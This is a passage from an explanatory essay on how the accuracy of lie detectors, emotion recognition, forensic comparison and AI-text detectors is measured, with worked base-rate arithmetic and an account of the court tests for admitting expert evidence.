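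The blogger then trained a simple statistical model on the internal activity of Ministral-3-8B, a far smaller language model, as it processed the transcripts. The statistical model got 139 of the 159 pairs right (87%), which would be unusually high accuracy for a lie detector.

The method seems to detect whether the speaker really likes the person, and probably doesn't detect lying in general. If it did, the pattern that marked a false "I like him" should also have marked a false "I can't stand him", but the blogger found that the two patterns were unrelated or even slightly opposed. Detecting the speaker's real feeling is enough to catch these lies because the statement itself reveals which feeling the speaker claims. The method might expose insincere praise in a reference letter, but there is no reason to expect it to work on an employee who denies taking a file.

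### When most people are honest

Experiments usually contain about as many lies as truths, but offices and airports don't. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) describes 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. In one study, it judged most people to be lying, so it was right about 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*).

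With equal numbers of liars and honest people, those two rates give an overall accuracy of 53%. If nine people in ten are honest, the same rates give 26%. Similarly, in one set of interviews where human judges score over 70%, Gemini scored 15.9% once the share of liars was realistic. The model is old, and a newer one may call fewer people liars, but the same arithmetic applies to any lie detector.

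The polygraph is the best-known example. It records heart rate and other bodily reactions while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the answers are honest. But a truthful person may show the same reactions out of fear of failing the test. An American court excluded an early lie test in the Frye case of 1923, but US agencies still use polygraphs to screen staff.

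The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for the US government. In 52 sets of laboratory data, the median accuracy score was 0.86 on an index equivalent to the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought the studies almost certainly overstated accuracy in the field, and that screening would be even less accurate because its questions are vaguer.

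The council illustrated what this means for screening with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, and a polygraph with an index of 0.90, which is better than the evidence supports. Examiners can set the test to be sensitive or strict.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
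| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

On the sensitive setting, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail. The likelihood ratio is 80/16 = 5, so failing multiplies the odds that a person is a spy by five. But the odds were 1 to 999 before the test, so they rise to only about 1 to 200. If half the people tested were guilty, the odds would rise from 1 to 1 to 5 to 1, an 83% chance of guilt. A failed polygraph can therefore be fairly strong evidence against one of two suspects in a theft but almost worthless against a randomly chosen employee.

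A program with the 74.4% average accuracy that Loconte and colleagues found would do even worse. If it were equally accurate on lies and truths, it would catch about seven of the ten spies and flag some 2,560 loyal employees.

The National Research Council advised that an employee's failed polygraph screening should lead at most to further investigation. It also accepted that polygraphs can be useful even when they are inaccurate, because people who believe in them may confess or decide not to apply. This complicates examiners' testimony that the polygraph works, because a confession shows that the person believed in the test, and an impressive-looking empty box might have produced it too. Confessions prompted by an AI lie detector would likewise not show that it was accurate.

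Before Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors in 1988, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered after wrongly failing polygraphs, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). The ban exempted government agencies. The Department of Energy, whose screening had prompted the council's review, later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

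Slides showed that by July 2026 the Pentagon was also preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces (Sternstein, 2026, *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*). When Defense News asked about criticism of these plans, the agency that vets security clearances replied that its polygraph project includes no language models, voice analysis or analysis of fleeting facial expressions. The reply did not cover other models in the slides, which scan language for "deceptive speech".

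### Whether a face reveals a feeling

Interest in fleeting expressions goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that they reveal emotions a person is trying to hide. The US Transportation Security Administration drew on this idea when it trained airport staff to spot potential terrorists by 94 criteria. It spent $900 million on the programme between 2007 and 2013 without scientific validation, according to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026). Programs trained on text do beat unaided people at spotting lies in experiments, so the article's headline goes too far in calling AI "no better at spotting a liar than we are". The description is fair for the chatbots that Markowitz and Levine tested.

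Researchers dispute how reliably ordinary facial expressions show emotion. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 studies of the common belief that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but much of the time they cry, smile, keep a straight face or do something else. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Using scowls to detect anger therefore misses many cases and produces many false positives. Both error rates vary between cultures and situations, so a system tested in one setting may fail in another.

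Alan Cowen and three colleagues responded to the review in *Mapping the Passions* (2019), published alongside it. They argued that researchers had studied too few emotions and relied too much on still photographs of posed faces. In their view, people express many more emotions than the traditional six by combining face, voice and posture, and studies that allow for this find much more information in expressions. A later study by Cowen's group used a neural network to analyse expressions in millions of online videos and found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world.

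That is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that one person's feelings can be identified from a camera image, because the network learned its categories from people's labels of faces, and a wedding video does not show whether a particular guest was happy. The two sides agree that faces carry some information about emotion but disagree about how much. The question is hard to settle partly because nobody has an independent measure of the feeling itself. Researchers have to rely on what people say they feel, what observers think they feel, or what the situation would normally make them feel. A system can therefore agree with observers almost perfectly and still be wrong about a person's feelings when the observers are wrong.

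### The European ban

European law makes a similar distinction. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, identifying that someone is smiling does not count as emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy does. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban also covers job interviews and school admissions.

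The EU AI Act cites scientific doubts about emotion recognition systems, including their limited reliability and the difficulty of applying them across different groups. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says the main reason for banning them at work and in education is the imbalance of power, which makes it hard for workers and students to refuse. This explains why a call centre may use voice analysis to track its customers' emotions but not its employees'.

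The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It doesn't cover a manager who pastes an employee's email into a chatbot and asks whether the employee is angry, although the evidence for that judgment may be no better. It is also unclear how far the ban covers lie detection. The Act's general definition of emotion recognition includes inferring a person's intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers both.

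The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept this ban. Emotion recognition in other settings remains legal but counts as "high-risk", which will bring additional requirements. The amendment postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

### The sex of a retina

People's sense of what a machine can't know can be wrong. Eye specialists thought a machine couldn't tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph, which doctors take to look for disease at the back of the eye. Specialists can't do it by looking, and they knew of no difference between men's and women's retinas that would make it possible.

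In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google published *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*. They had trained a neural network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients, mainly to see whether it could predict the risk of heart disease. On new patients, it distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 and estimated age with an average error of about 3.25 years.

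Edward Korot and colleagues confirmed the result for sex in 2021, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Their model, which doctors built without writing code, was right for about 87% of test photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, but for only 79% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. At the hospital, accuracy was 85% for healthy eyes and 69% for eyes with disease at the centre of the retina. Even a well-supported judgment can therefore become much less reliable on a different group of patients.

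None of this is a reason to trust a chatbot's opinion of a retina, because these networks had been trained for the task on tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled photographs. But the specialists' doubts had been a poor guide, and finding that out took little more than medical records and a test.

In some of Lee's sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to match the answers and replied that nobody can reliably infer age or sex from an anonymous writing sample. That was a sensible response to three short texts, but the general claim needs evidence as much as DeepSeek's confident guesses do. A test on a few thousand writers of known age could show that the claim is wrong.

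## How forensic science measures error rates

A test on patients of known sex showed that a machine could tell a person's sex from a retina, which eye specialists had doubted. By contrast, for most of the twentieth century, the forensic examiners who compared fingerprints, bullets and bite marks for the courts were sure they could name the source, but hardly anyone tested them on cases with known answers to find out how often they were right.

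### Experience, confidence and a century in court

Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, the often smudged or partial mark left at a crime scene, with a clean print taken from a known person. Police have used the technique for more than a century, and in 1984 an FBI publication called it "infallible". Examiners attributed the known mistakes to human error, testifying that the method always gave the right answer when correctly applied and so had an error rate of zero. But the last step of the method is the examiner's judgment, so the method has no error rate separate from the examiner's.

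A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that its error rate was one in 11 million, because the FBI had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, explains that he wrongly assumed every mistake had come to light. In casework nobody knows for certain who left a print, so a wrong match that helps to convict someone looks just like a right one. When the FBI later tested examiners on prints of known origin, it found error rates of roughly one in several hundred.

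Experience is also weak evidence of accuracy. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but an examiner rarely finds out whether two bullets came from the same gun. In an Australian study, 15 forensic dentists judged whether six injuries were bite marks. Those with more than 20 years of experience tended to disagree most widely about whether teeth had made a mark. A chatbot that has judged who wrote a million texts has much the same problem, since its users seldom learn the answer.

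Confidence was even built into the rules. The American association of firearms examiners says that two marks have a common origin when they are in "sufficient agreement", which it defines as agreement so close that it is a "practical impossibility" for another tool to have made the mark. PCAST objected that this was circular. The FBI Laboratory answered by defining "practical impossibility" as the certainty an examiner has once the marks agree sufficiently, which is also circular.

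Other researchers tried to prove that every finger, gun or shoe is unique. One examined 39 pairs of the same model of running shoe, all worn by one man over eight years, and found small differences between their prints. This finding is believable, but the runner made the prints carefully, with polished soles on sheets of paper. The study does not show how often an examiner would pick the wrong shoe from a partial print on a kitchen floor.

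### What the two reports put in their place

*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 National Academy of Sciences report requested by Congress, reviewed forensic methods from DNA to bite marks. It concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with high certainty. It described the claim of a zero error rate as unrealistic and called for studies that count false positives and false negatives.

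PCAST's report, the source of the distinction between foundational validity and validity as applied, accepted only black-box studies as evidence that a method based on human judgment is valid. These studies give examiners cases with known answers and score their conclusions. The report did not accept training, certification, professional societies or years of practice as substitutes. It also required more than one study, conducted by separate groups, to establish a method's validity.

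Fingerprint comparison and the simpler kinds of DNA analysis met this standard. Firearms comparison fell short because it had only one suitable study. PCAST found no studies that supported bite-mark analysis, microscopic hair comparison, or matching a shoeprint to one particular shoe.

The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA, 2016), which represents American prosecutors, objected that PCAST had "unilaterally imposed" its criteria without citing any authority for them, and had wrongly treated these disciplines as branches of metrology, the science of measurement. The Justice Department responded that PCAST had overlooked many published studies. PCAST invited everyone to submit relevant studies and reviewed more than 400 papers. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) reported that the department ultimately had no further studies to offer.

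Some fingerprint examiners compared themselves to doctors, who often treat patients on experience alone. PCAST replied that patients, unlike defendants, consent to what is done to them and stand to benefit from it. Hair comparison specialists acknowledged that their error rate was unknown but denied that this made their field less scientific. Yet a 2002 FBI study had used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners could not tell apart under the microscope, and found that 11% came from different people.

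The prosecutors have a point about the details, since scientists could reasonably have set a minimum other than two studies. But none of PCAST's critics suggested another way to find out how often an examiner is right.

### How a black-box study works

In the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study, for example, researchers assembled 744 pairs of prints, each with a latent print and a clean one. They knew that 520 of the pairs came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers.

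The researchers then made the different-finger pairs realistically hard. When police search a database for a latent print, the computer returns the prints that look most like it, so an innocent person who turns up in the search will have an unusually similar print. The researchers reproduced this by searching a database of 58 million prints and choosing a close match from the wrong finger. Random pairs would have been easier to tell apart and made the examiners look more accurate.

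Each of 169 examiners received 100 pairs of prints and called each pair an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. The examiners did not know the answers. Nobody they deal with should know them either, because even experts are open to suggestion. In a small experiment in 2006, researchers gave five examiners pairs of prints that the same examiners had matched in real cases five years earlier, but led them to believe the pairs came from a notorious FBI misidentification. Four of the five no longer called the prints a match.

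A test should also include some items whose true source is not among the choices. In several firearms studies, examiners compared fired bullets or cartridge cases with samples from a few guns, and the gun that had fired each item was always among them. An examiner could score perfectly by picking the closest match every time. The head of a US defence laboratory compared such tests to Sudoku, because each answer helps to fill in the next. In a real case, a detective may have only one suspect's gun, which may not have fired the bullet. Similarly, a manager may ask a chatbot which of four employees wrote a complaint when none of them did.

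Whoever runs the study should have no stake in the result and should fix the scoring rules in advance. The FBI study was not fully independent, because the FBI employs fingerprint examiners. The Defense Department paid the Ames Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory with no ties to law enforcement, to run the firearms test.

Finally, the researchers count the errors and calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. Suppose examiners make no false positives in 100 independent tests. They may have been lucky, so their true error rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of making no errors is (1 − p)^100, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3%, so 3% is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. After only ten tests without an error, the bound is 26%, so a short record without errors is weak evidence of a low error rate.

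### The fingerprint and firearms results

The table gives PCAST's figures for the main studies. The percentages cover only comparisons in which the items came from different sources and the examiner reached a conclusion.

| Study | False positives | Rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI (2011) | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% (1 in 604) | 0.33% (1 in 306) |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police (2014) | 42 of 995 | 4.2% (1 in 24) | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
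| Firearms, Ames Laboratory (2014) | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% (1 in 66) | 2.2% (1 in 46) |
| Firearms, four studies with the right gun always present | 2 of 10,207 | 0.02% (1 in 5,103) | 0.06% (1 in 1,612) |

Examiners in the four studies in the last row had a false positive rate about 75 times lower than those in the Ames study, probably in large part because the design of those four studies always included the right gun.

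The error rates in the two fingerprint studies differ by a factor of 25. The Miami-Dade researchers thought 35 of their 42 errors were probably clerical, such as an examiner writing down the wrong finger. Without those, their rate drops to 0.7%. PCAST reported the rate with and without these errors but considered it improper to remove errors after seeing the results. That seems right, since a clerical error in a real case could also send the police after the wrong person. Even the lower FBI rate is far higher than mock jurors expected in one study, where they guessed that fingerprint examiners make one false match in 5.5 million comparisons.

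An average error rate can also hide large differences between examiners. Five of the 218 examiners in the Ames study made 20 of its 22 false positives. Each examiner had ten different-source comparisons, so those five were wrong about 40% of the time, while the other 213 were wrong about once in a thousand comparisons, and the 1.5% average describes neither group. A defendant needs to know which kind of examiner looked at his gun, and the only way to find out is to test that examiner.

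Larger studies have since appeared. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (2023), Monson, Smith and Peters of the FBI reported on 173 volunteers who made 8,640 comparisons. They estimated false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, and again a few examiners made most of the errors. For fingerprints, Hicklin and colleagues (2025) tested 156 examiners on prints from database searches and found wrong matches in 0.2% of different-source comparisons. That is close to the FBI's 2011 result and makes Miami-Dade's 4.2% look less typical. The firearms study partly provides the replication PCAST had asked for, but how far depends on how one counts inconclusive answers.

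### The dispute over inconclusive answers

Examiners in the Ames study made 2,178 comparisons between cartridge cases and guns that had not fired them. They correctly excluded the gun 1,421 times, wrongly matched it 22 times and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. The false positive rate depends on how the inconclusive answers are counted.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
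| Left out | 22 / (22 + 1,421) | 1.5% |
| Counted as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Counted as errors | (22 + 735) / 2,178 | 34.8% |

PCAST leaves inconclusive results out of the error rate, because prosecutors normally bring a match to court, not an inconclusive result. It gives the example of a hypothetical method that produces 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no right answers in 1,000 tests. If the inconclusive results are counted, the method's error rate is 1%, even though every match it reported was wrong.

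Examiners say that "inconclusive" is often the correct answer. A gun may leave too few clear marks to support any conclusion, and some laboratories require very strong evidence to exclude a gun. In one older FBI study, examiners called 97% of the different-source comparisons inconclusive and made no false matches. Counting those inconclusive answers as false positives would give the examiners an absurd false positive rate of 97%.

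Critics reply that examiners who know they are being tested can avoid mistakes by calling every difficult case inconclusive, then be less cautious in real casework. The Ames study gives them some support. Examiners called about a third of the different-source comparisons inconclusive, but only about 1% of the same-source ones. If unclear marks were the only cause, the two shares should have been closer. Examiners seem to have been much more willing to declare a match than to rule a gun out, which puts people whose guns were not used in the crime at a disadvantage.

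The 34.8% figure is important because it measures how often examiners failed to clear a gun that had not fired the cartridge. Calling it a false positive rate is misleading, because most of those failures were inconclusive results rather than false matches. For a juror who has just heard that a gun matched, 1.5% is the more useful figure. The later FBI study included inconclusives in its totals, and they made up about two-thirds of the different-source bullet comparisons. Leaving them out would roughly triple its false positive rate for bullets, to about 2%. Researchers who publish the counts of matches, exclusions and inconclusives let readers make such conversions.

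The same question arises whenever an AI detector declines to answer. Someone comparing two detectors should check whether the more accurate one scored higher only because it skipped the hard texts.

### Volunteers and missing answers

Black-box studies mostly rely on volunteers, and PCAST warned that better examiners are more likely to volunteer. In *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2023), the statisticians Khan and Carriquiry found evidence in a well-known firearms study that the kind of examiner who took part may make fewer errors than examiners in general.

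Error rates can also be too low when participants don't return the hard comparisons. Suppose researchers send out 1,000 comparisons and get 700 back with seven errors, a rate of 1%. If examiners skipped the other 300 because they were hard, and would have got 5% of them wrong, the full set would contain 22 errors, or 2.2%. Khan and Carriquiry found signs of this in a study of latent prints, where the missing answers did not look like a random sample. A confidence bound doesn't correct for this problem, because it accounts only for chance and assumes that the returned answers are a random sample.

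Examiners raise the serious objection that the studies leave out a safeguard used in many laboratories, where a second examiner checks every identification. The Justice Department doubted that its own laboratory's error rate could be as high as Miami-Dade's, because these checks would have exposed it. It also suggested multiplying the two examiners' error rates, so that two rates of 1 in 100 would give a combined rate of 1 in 10,000.

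PCAST rejected multiplying the two examiners' error rates because both may make the same mistake on a difficult print. The second examiner also often knows what the first decided. In the Miami-Dade study, a second examiner rechecked 15 of the 42 false matches and repeated none. But with only 15 checks, the true repeat rate could still be as high as about 18%. A second check very probably helps, but nobody has measured how much.

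Mixing undisclosed test cases into examiners' ordinary work answers both criticisms better, because examiners can't volunteer, skip the hard cases or take special care. Some examiners doubt that this is practical everywhere, since laboratories handle evidence in different ways. The Houston Forensic Science Center was doing it with its firearms examiners by 2016. It would be much easier with a chatbot, which has no workload to disrupt. An editor could include a few old stories of known origin among this year's entries.

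### The same arithmetic for AI detectors

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of chatbots as detectors of machine-written text. It collected 37,575 documents but scored only the 36,427 that every model answered, after removing refusals and documents with ambiguous labels. Excluding the other 3% probably has little effect on the overall accuracy, but it could affect an error rate of one in ten thousand if the removed documents were the confusing ones.

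According to the published figures, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, an observed rate of 0.01%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.05%. Pangram's detector flagged none, so the same bound is about 0.03%.

These bounds assume that each text is an independent test. In Epoch AI's test, two of the three detectors flagged none of the 495 human passages, which gives a bound of 0.6%. But The Decoder reports that the passages came from 99 authors, an average of five each. A detector that misjudges a writer's style will probably do so in more than one passage. In the extreme case, where each author counts as a single test, the bound rises to 3%.

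The proportion of accusations that would be right also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of entries written by AI. If AI wrote 5% of the entries in a contest with 7,806, as many as the Commonwealth prize drew in 2026, about 390 would be machine-written and 7,416 human. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody knows the real share. A detector that catches 97% of machine text, as Carbon did, would correctly flag about 379 entries. The table shows how many human entries it would also flag at four false positive rates.

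| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Human entries flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Carbon on English human texts | 1 | 99.8% |
| 0.05% | Upper bound for the same result | 4 | 99% |
| 0.5% | Carbon on new articles that Pangram labelled human | 37 | 91% |
| 3.8% | Originality.ai in Epoch's test | 282 | 57% |

At a false positive rate of 3.8%, a detector would be right about more than 96% of human writers, but more than two in five of the people it flagged would be innocent. That share depends just as much on the assumed base rate. If AI wrote 1% of the entries, 66% of the flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and about a fifth would be correct at 3.8%.

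A likelihood ratio separates the evidence a detector provides from what people believed beforehand. The National Academy of Sciences report gives the example of carpet fibres at a crime scene that match a suspect's carpet. If half the homes in town have that carpet, the match is weak evidence, because it would be quite likely even if the suspect were innocent.

Suppose the detector flags one entry, and its false positive rate is 0.5%. The flag has a probability of 97% if AI wrote the entry and 0.5% if a person did, so the likelihood ratio is 97/0.5 = 194. PCAST's formula for the probability that a match is right, in this case that AI wrote the entry, is

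LR / (LR + odds against)

where the odds against are those that held before the test. With 5% of entries machine-written, they are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the result is 194/(194 + 19), or 91%, as in the table.

The ratio of 194 compares how probable the flag is if AI wrote the text with how probable it is if the writer did. It does not mean the odds are 194 to 1 that she cheated, because those odds also depend on the other evidence about who wrote it. Suppose she wrote her story in a supervised workshop, and the editor had put the odds against AI at 999 to 1 before seeing the flag. The flag would then leave only a 16% chance that AI wrote it. PCAST makes the same point with a juror who hears that a test has a false positive rate of 1 in 100, but also that two witnesses saw the defendant 1,000 miles away. The juror may sensibly decide that this match is a false positive.

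Even if it were certain that she had help with the text, she might not be guilty, because the contest's rules may allow that help. Similarly, a fingerprint on a window shows that someone touched the window, but that person may have been a guest.

Careful wording is a poor substitute for measured error rates. Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, describe experiments by Garrett and colleagues in which mock jurors read different versions of a firearms expert's conclusion. Every version that indicated a match led to more guilty verdicts than an inconclusive result did. Only the weakest wording, that the gun "cannot be excluded", led to clearly fewer guilty verdicts than the stronger ones. An editor who reads "likely AI-generated" may well give the hedge little weight, as those jurors did.

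### Whether this text resembles those tested

All these calculations use an error rate measured on other people's texts. PCAST's addendum states that a study shows a method to be reliable only within the bounds set by its test problems. A fingerprint examiner who cites the FBI study's figure of 1 in 306 should therefore show that the print in this case is about as clear as the prints in the study. If it is a smear on a rough surface, the true error rate could be much higher, and testing additional clear prints would not reveal this.

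Carbon's false positive rate was about fifty times higher on new news articles than on the older texts, if Pangram's labels for those articles are right. The 0.05% bound did not account for this increase because it covers only chance variation within the original collection. The share of machine text that a detector catches can also change. In Epoch's test, the detectors missed at most 0.7% of machine text when the model had no writing samples to imitate, but 13% on average when it had five samples of an author's work. In scientific writing, the samples raised the share missed to about a quarter or more.

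An editor judging a story like Nazir's would need an error rate measured on similar stories. If nobody has tested any, the editor can still cite the rate for essays and news, but has to argue that the difference doesn't matter, and a more precise rate won't help with that argument.

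## How courts decide whether a technique may be used

An editor who relies on a detector's error rate has to argue that the tested texts resemble the story at hand, but nobody has to check that argument, whereas in court a judge does. When one side offers an expert, the other can object, and the judge then rules on admissibility, meaning whether the jury may hear the evidence. The jury decides how much weight to give the evidence it hears. A judge can therefore keep an untested technique out of a trial, though for most of the past century judges rarely did so.

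### The American tests

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to testify that he had passed an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court ruled against admitting the testimony because a scientific technique must have gained "general acceptance" in its field, and the test had not.

The Frye test requires a judge only to find out what the specialists think, not to understand the science. The result therefore depends on who counts as a specialist. If the field of bite-mark analysis consists of the dentists who practise it, nearly everyone in the field accepts it.

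In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a morning-sickness drug had caused their sons' birth defects. Their experts relied partly on an unpublished reanalysis of earlier studies, which the lower courts rejected under *Frye*. The Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, had replaced *Frye* in federal courts. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's method was scientifically valid and relevant to the case. The Court suggested that they consider the method's known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether it had been tested, peer reviewed, and generally accepted. No single factor is decisive, so a judge can admit a method with an unknown error rate.

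*Daubert* was about science, and some experts argued that it did not apply to skills learned through experience. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a fatal crash that followed a tyre blowout. An analyst had examined the tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect, on the theory that misuse would have left at least two of four signs. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the analyst's opinion and held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony. A firearms examiner therefore could not avoid scrutiny by calling the work a craft.

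Since 2000, Rule 702, the federal rule on experts, has required testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. The last two requirements roughly match foundational validity and validity as applied.

Many courts nevertheless treated these requirements as questions about how much weight the testimony deserved, and left them to the jury. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives this as the reason for a 2023 amendment. The party offering an expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. The judge has to find the method reliable enough for the jury to hear the expert's conclusion, but doesn't have to believe the conclusion.

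These rules bind only federal courts. Most states follow some version of Daubert, but a few, including New York and Washington, still use Frye.

### Cusum in the English courts

English judges had no such list of considerations in the early 1990s. Under *R v Turner* (1975), an expert could give an opinion on matters outside a jury's ordinary knowledge. Judges also expected a recognised body of expertise but did not ask for an error rate. An authorship technique called cusum (short for "cumulative sum") passed this test easily.

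Andrew Morton, a Scottish minister who had used statistics to study the letters of St Paul, developed and promoted cusum. He claimed that each person uses certain kinds of words at a nearly constant rate in both speech and writing. One such "habit" was the use of words that have two or three letters or begin with a vowel. On this theory, if the rate changed partway through a confession, someone else, perhaps a police officer, might have composed part of it.

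The analyst counts the words in each sentence, subtracts the average sentence length and keeps a running total. The same procedure for the habit words gives a second running total. In symbols, for the first k sentences,

W_k = Σ(w_i − w̄) and H_k = Σ(h_i − h̄)

where w_i is the number of words in sentence i, h_i is the number of habit words, and w̄ and h̄ are their averages. If habit words always make up the same share p of a sentence, then H_k = p × W_k throughout. The analyst plots both totals, rescales one chart and lays it over the other. The two lines should coincide if one person wrote everything.

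The invented example below has five sentences. In the one-writer case, half of all words are habit words. In the two-writer case, a second person writes the last two sentences and uses habit words two-thirds of the time.

| Sentence | Words | Running total, words | Habit words, one writer | Running total | Habit words, two writers | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 5 | −4 | 5 | −5 |
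| 2 | 20 | −6 | 10 | −3 | 10 | −5 |
| 3 | 30 | +6 | 15 | +3 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| 5 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

With one writer, the habit total is always exactly half the word total, so the charts coincide. With two, they separate.

Real people are not this regular. Suppose a statement has 20 sentences of 20 words, and habit words make up 50% of the first half and 55% of the second because two people wrote it. The charts will then be about five words apart at the midpoint. But if one person wrote the whole statement and each word had an even chance of being a habit word, a gap at least that large would still appear about a third of the time, because the standard deviation of the gap is also five words. The analyst could also choose which habit to count and how to scale the charts, and no fixed rule determined how large a gap was meaningful.

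In July 1991, the Court of Appeal in London heard cusum evidence in Tommy McCrossen's successful appeal. Leicester Crown Court heard it that November at the trial of Frank Beck, who had run children's homes. The charts looked scientific, and few lawyers or opposing experts knew enough about the technique to challenge it.

Independent tests followed within a few years. The psychologist David Canter, in *An Evaluation of the "Cusum" Stylistic Analysis of Confessions* (1992), and the forensic scientist R. A. Hardcastle, in *Forensic Linguistics* (1993), found that the charts did not reliably distinguish one author from several. *A Critical Examination of Assumptions Underlying the Cusum Technique* (Sanford and colleagues, 1994) found that people's habits were not constant in the way Morton claimed and the method required. In 1997, Canter and Chester found that a more objective statistical version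 was unreliable too. Cusum largely disappeared from criminal trials, although its supporters went on defending it.

A judge applying Daubert in 1991 would have had good reason to exclude cusum, since nobody outside Morton's circle had tested it. A jury can't give a technique the right weight without knowing how often it fails. This is true whichever side offers the technique, though excluding cusum might have seemed harsh on a defendant who said the police had invented his confession. The tests that settled whether cusum worked needed little more than texts of known authorship, so someone could have run them before it reached court.

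### What England and Wales require now

In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that English criminal courts admitted expert evidence too readily and recommended a statutory reliability test. The government declined to legislate, but since 2014 official directions to the criminal courts have listed factors that judges should consider, including the quality of the expert's data, the validity of the methods and the margin of uncertainty. The list resembles the one in Daubert.

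The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 added a check that applies before a case reaches court. It required the regulator, the official who oversees forensic work in England and Wales, to publish a code of practice, which took effect in October 2023. Forensic providers must validate their methods for the activities the code covers, and many need outside accreditation. Experts must declare whether they have complied with the code. A court may take a breach into account, though a breach doesn't automatically make evidence inadmissible. The regulator can also order a provider to stop work that puts the course of justice at substantial risk.

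Unlike a courtroom objection, a code like this doesn't depend on a defence lawyer noticing the problem and finding the money for a rival expert. However, it applies only to the forensic activities it lists.

### Similarities without a name

Some American judges have let experts compare pieces of writing but not say who wrote them. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey let James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had worked on the Unabomber case, point out similarities between threatening letters and the defendant's known writing. The court did not let him tell the jury that the defendant had written the letters, because no adequate tests showed how often such conclusions were right. A federal judge in Massachusetts had made a similar ruling about handwriting in *United States v. Hines* (1999).

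The compromise has some merit because jurors can see for themselves that two letters share a misspelling, and they can judge an expert's list of similarities much better than an unexplained conclusion. But a shared misspelling is evidence only to the extent that it is rare, and jurors may not know how common it is. That leaves jurors to work out how much the similarities prove, which is the hardest step and one they are poorly equipped to take.

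The compromise suits language models even less. Claude Fable 5.2's success rate at naming authors has been measured on several kinds of text. Its explanations are less dependable, and when Claude Opus 4.7 correctly named Kelsey Piper as the author of a text, she found some of its reasons absurd. A court that admitted the model's list of similarities but excluded the name would keep the part with less evidence behind it. It makes more sense to admit or exclude a model's conclusion according to the model's error rate on similar writers and texts.

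### How precedent kept weak techniques in court

The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2009 that courts had been "utterly ineffective" at dealing with forensic methods that lack an error rate, even though Daubert and Kumho should have made such methods harder to admit as evidence.

In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeal court upheld testimony from three dentists who had matched a defendant's teeth to an unusually clear wound on a victim's nose. The court recognised that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks, but it allowed the evidence largely because jurors could check the comparison themselves against the models and photographs. Later courts cited *Marx* when they admitted bite-mark evidence, including comparisons with much poorer marks on skin. As the rulings accumulated, judges could point to a long record of acceptance that consisted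 largely of judges citing one another. Bite-mark evidence helped to convict people who later proved to be innocent.

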